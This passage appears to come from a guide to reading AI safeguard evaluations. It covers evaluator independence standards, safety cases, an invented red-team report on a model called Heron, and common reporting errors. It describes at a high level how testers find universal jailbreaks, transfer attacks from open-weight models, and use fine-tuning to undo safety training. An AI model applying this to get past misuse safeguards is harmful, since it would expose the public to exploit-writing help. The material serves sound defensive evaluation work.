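Readers also need to know the terms under which the evaluators worked. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators who work inside companies to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of their work. It also asks companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good example. It opens with these terms and calls the work a preliminary assessment.

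The forum, a network of outside evaluators, had already published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as covering independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, and Transluce, another evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page. Evaluators therefore helped write the standard that readers are supposed to judge them by.

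In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. One question covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they have just left such a job or hope to get one. METR answered "No" for its October assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have answered "No" without disclosing the discussions.

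The criticism is fair, and this gap would be easy to close. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could set a similar period. It would be harder to deal with an evaluator who softens a finding in the hope of being invited back.

### Safety cases as a model

A safety case is a structured argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set one out for a hypothetical hosted assistant. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. To argue that the safeguards keep the risk from such people low, the developer has to defend several smaller claims, including these:

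- The test requests represent what a novice would ask for.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product.
- The testers are more skilled on average than the novices, and have enough resources and motivation.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in use.

A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the claim that fails. For example, if the developer tested a stricter filter than the one it released, the conclusion is unsupported even if the rest of the argument holds.

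The testers record how many requests they have fulfilled over time, which is more informative than a single success rate. Account bans would keep interrupting them, so the developer leaves their accounts open and tells them when it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the testers' total.

The developer then combines these hours with estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. Those estimates rely partly on expert surveys, so the final risk figure is much less certain than the hours.

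The outline also includes a claim that the assistant poses no risk of this kind except by helping novices. That claim doesn't cover a state that steals the weights. To apply the outline to hacking risks, a developer would have to show separately that thieves can't get the weights, or that the model would be of little use to them.

### A worked report

This example is invented. An outside evaluator tested Heron, a hosted model, to find out who could use it to write exploits. The evaluator's report starts with the test conditions.

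| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | Safeguard strength against customers; capability available to a thief; no comparison with other models |
| Attackers represented | An ordinary user; a well-funded expert who can only query; a thief with the weights |
| System tested | The version of 2 November with every safeguard except bans; for fine-tuning, a copy without filters |
| Tests | 3,000 requests sampled from customers' traffic; 1,000 questions using attacks from two open stand-ins; a manual search by experts; fine-tuning on examples of exploits |
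| Testers' access | Queries; notices showing which filter had blocked a request; fine-tuning on the developer's servers; no weights, activations or gradients |
| Attackers' access | User and expert: queries, with bans and no filter notices. Thief: everything, with no filters |
| How the testers bridged the gap | Stand-ins in place of gradients, with rehearsals on open models; fine-tuning to represent a thief; an estimate of the time that bans would add |
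| Budget | 200 expert hours; 40 fine-tuning steps |
| Validity checks | Two people reviewed 300 of the automated judge's verdicts and every apparent success |
| Terms | Unpaid; the developer could remove security details but could not change the conclusions |

The evaluator found no failures in the sampled requests. The stand-ins' attacks succeeded on 5% of questions, and the experts found one universal jailbreak after 200 hours. Heron completed 60% of a set of exploit tasks before its safety training and 5% afterwards. Fine-tuning raised this to 50%, restoring 45 of the 55 percentage points lost.

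| Result | Attacker | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 sampled requests | Ordinary user | Requests like these probably get forbidden help less than 0.1% of the time | Heron never gives forbidden help |
| | Well-funded expert | None, because the sample contained no deliberate search for weaknesses | Experts will succeed less than 0.1% of the time |
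| | Thief | None | A stolen copy would keep refusing |
| 5% success for attacks from stand-ins | Ordinary user | Someone who copies an attack made for another model will sometimes succeed | 5% of users will get forbidden help |
| | Well-funded expert | Experts can get past the safeguards on some questions without Heron's weights | Experts who adapt their attacks will succeed only 5% of the time |
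| | Thief | Prompts found with the weights could succeed far more often, judging by the rehearsals | A thief will succeed 5% of the time |
| One universal jailbreak after 200 hours | Ordinary user | Anyone who obtains this jailbreak can get past the safeguards until the developer blocks it | An ordinary user would need 200 hours |
| | Well-funded expert | A skilled team with this access can defeat the safeguards in 200 hours | Every team would need at least 200 hours |
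| | Thief | The same jailbreak would probably work on a stolen copy | A thief would need a jailbreak |
| Most of the suppressed ability restored by fine-tuning | Ordinary user | The ability is present, so only the safeguards keep it from users | Users can complete 50% of the tasks |
| | Well-funded expert | A good enough jailbreak might release much of this ability | The jailbreak that the experts found releases all of it |
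| | Thief | A thief with similar data could complete at least about 50% of the tasks | 50% is the most a thief could achieve |

The 200-hour figure needs particular care because it comes from a single success. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour, the average time to find one could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 7,900 hours. The filter notices may have helped the testers finish sooner than an outside expert would. An attacker doing the same work would have needed about 260 hours, because the developer would have banned them 30 times and replacing an account took 2 hours on average.

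The criminal group described earlier could do this. Two programmers working full time for three months have about 1,000 hours between them, though they might be less skilled than the testers.

The evaluator could summarise the findings like this:

> Our experts found one universal jailbreak in Heron after 200 hours. Bans would have added about 60 hours. We could also see which filters had blocked us, which customers cannot. Attacks developed on open models succeeded on 5% of questions. We found no failures in 3,000 sampled customer requests, so the failure rate in similar traffic is probably below 0.1%. These results apply only to people who query the version of 2 November. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and would face no filters. After brief fine-tuning, Heron completed 50% of our exploit tasks, and a thief could probably do better with more training. We did not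 have the weights, so we could not use gradients to attack Heron itself.

The evaluator should give the jailbreak's wording to the developer and publish a summary that states only how much effort the jailbreak took, which safeguards it defeated and what share of requests it worked on.

### Errors to look for in other people's reports

"No jailbreak found" means little unless the report also states how much effort testers spent looking. If experts need 200 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the chance is the same in every hour, a 40-hour test will find nothing 82% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common reasoning flaws includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence and being overconfident about attackers' limits. A report makes the second mistake if it dismisses a jailbreak because only experts could have found it, since experts can share what they find.

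Another error is to quote a result from a hosted system as if it applied to stolen weights. For example, OpenAI's 0% success rate for one jailbreak of GPT-5.6 applies only while the safeguards are running. Readers who see a claim that a model "cannot help with cyberattacks" should check whether anyone tested the model with its safeguards off.

Readers should also be wary of a low success rate from a single attack method. On GPT-5 Mini, a fixed attack always failed but an adaptive search usually succeeded. A good report lists the methods the testers tried and explains how they changed their approach after failures.

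Finally, the developer may have changed a filter after the evaluation without anyone testing the new one. Developers often make such changes to fix what the testers found, but the new filter may recognise only the wording of the known jailbreak, or have a weakness that the old one lacked. AISI, for example, could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A report on such a model should identify the version the testers attacked and the version customers received, and state who, if anyone, tested the changes.

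### When to test again

New weights are the clearest reason to repeat a test. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes AISI's tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The 32-step attack would take human experts about 20 hours. The earlier version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time, so the later version may be no better. But Anthropic's partners received the later version, and the earlier score might have badly understated what that version could do.

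Other events make only some of the results out of date.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Least new test |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including after further training or compression | Every result | Capability tests and known attacks, then expert attacks |
| A change to a filter, the system prompt or the rules on accounts | Safeguard results | Known attacks and variations on them; expert attacks if the change is large |
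| A new feature, such as fine-tuning or token probabilities | Safeguard results for customers who can use it | Attacks that use the feature |
| A new attack technique, or a jailbreak in circulation | Safeguard results | The new attack, adapted to the target |
| A better harness or much cheaper computing | Capability scores and costs per success | The same tasks with the new harness or budget |
| A stronger open-weight model | Results from stand-ins, and estimates of what the safeguards still protect | Attacks developed on the new model, and a comparison of capabilities |
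| Theft of the weights | Any decision that relied on filters or bans | Fine-tuning with the thief's likely data and budget |

Some products change too often for a full retest each time. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, so nobody could spend 200 expert hours on each version. The developer could replay known attacks automatically after every update and reserve expert testing for larger changes.

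Clymer and colleagues also have testers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets. The developer pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls below what a novice might spend. A falling price would be a good reason to retest even if the developer had changed nothing, because it would suggest that jailbreaks had become easier to find. The developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses its limit. The example allows a month for this, a period that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary, so a real developer would have to show how quickly it can respond.
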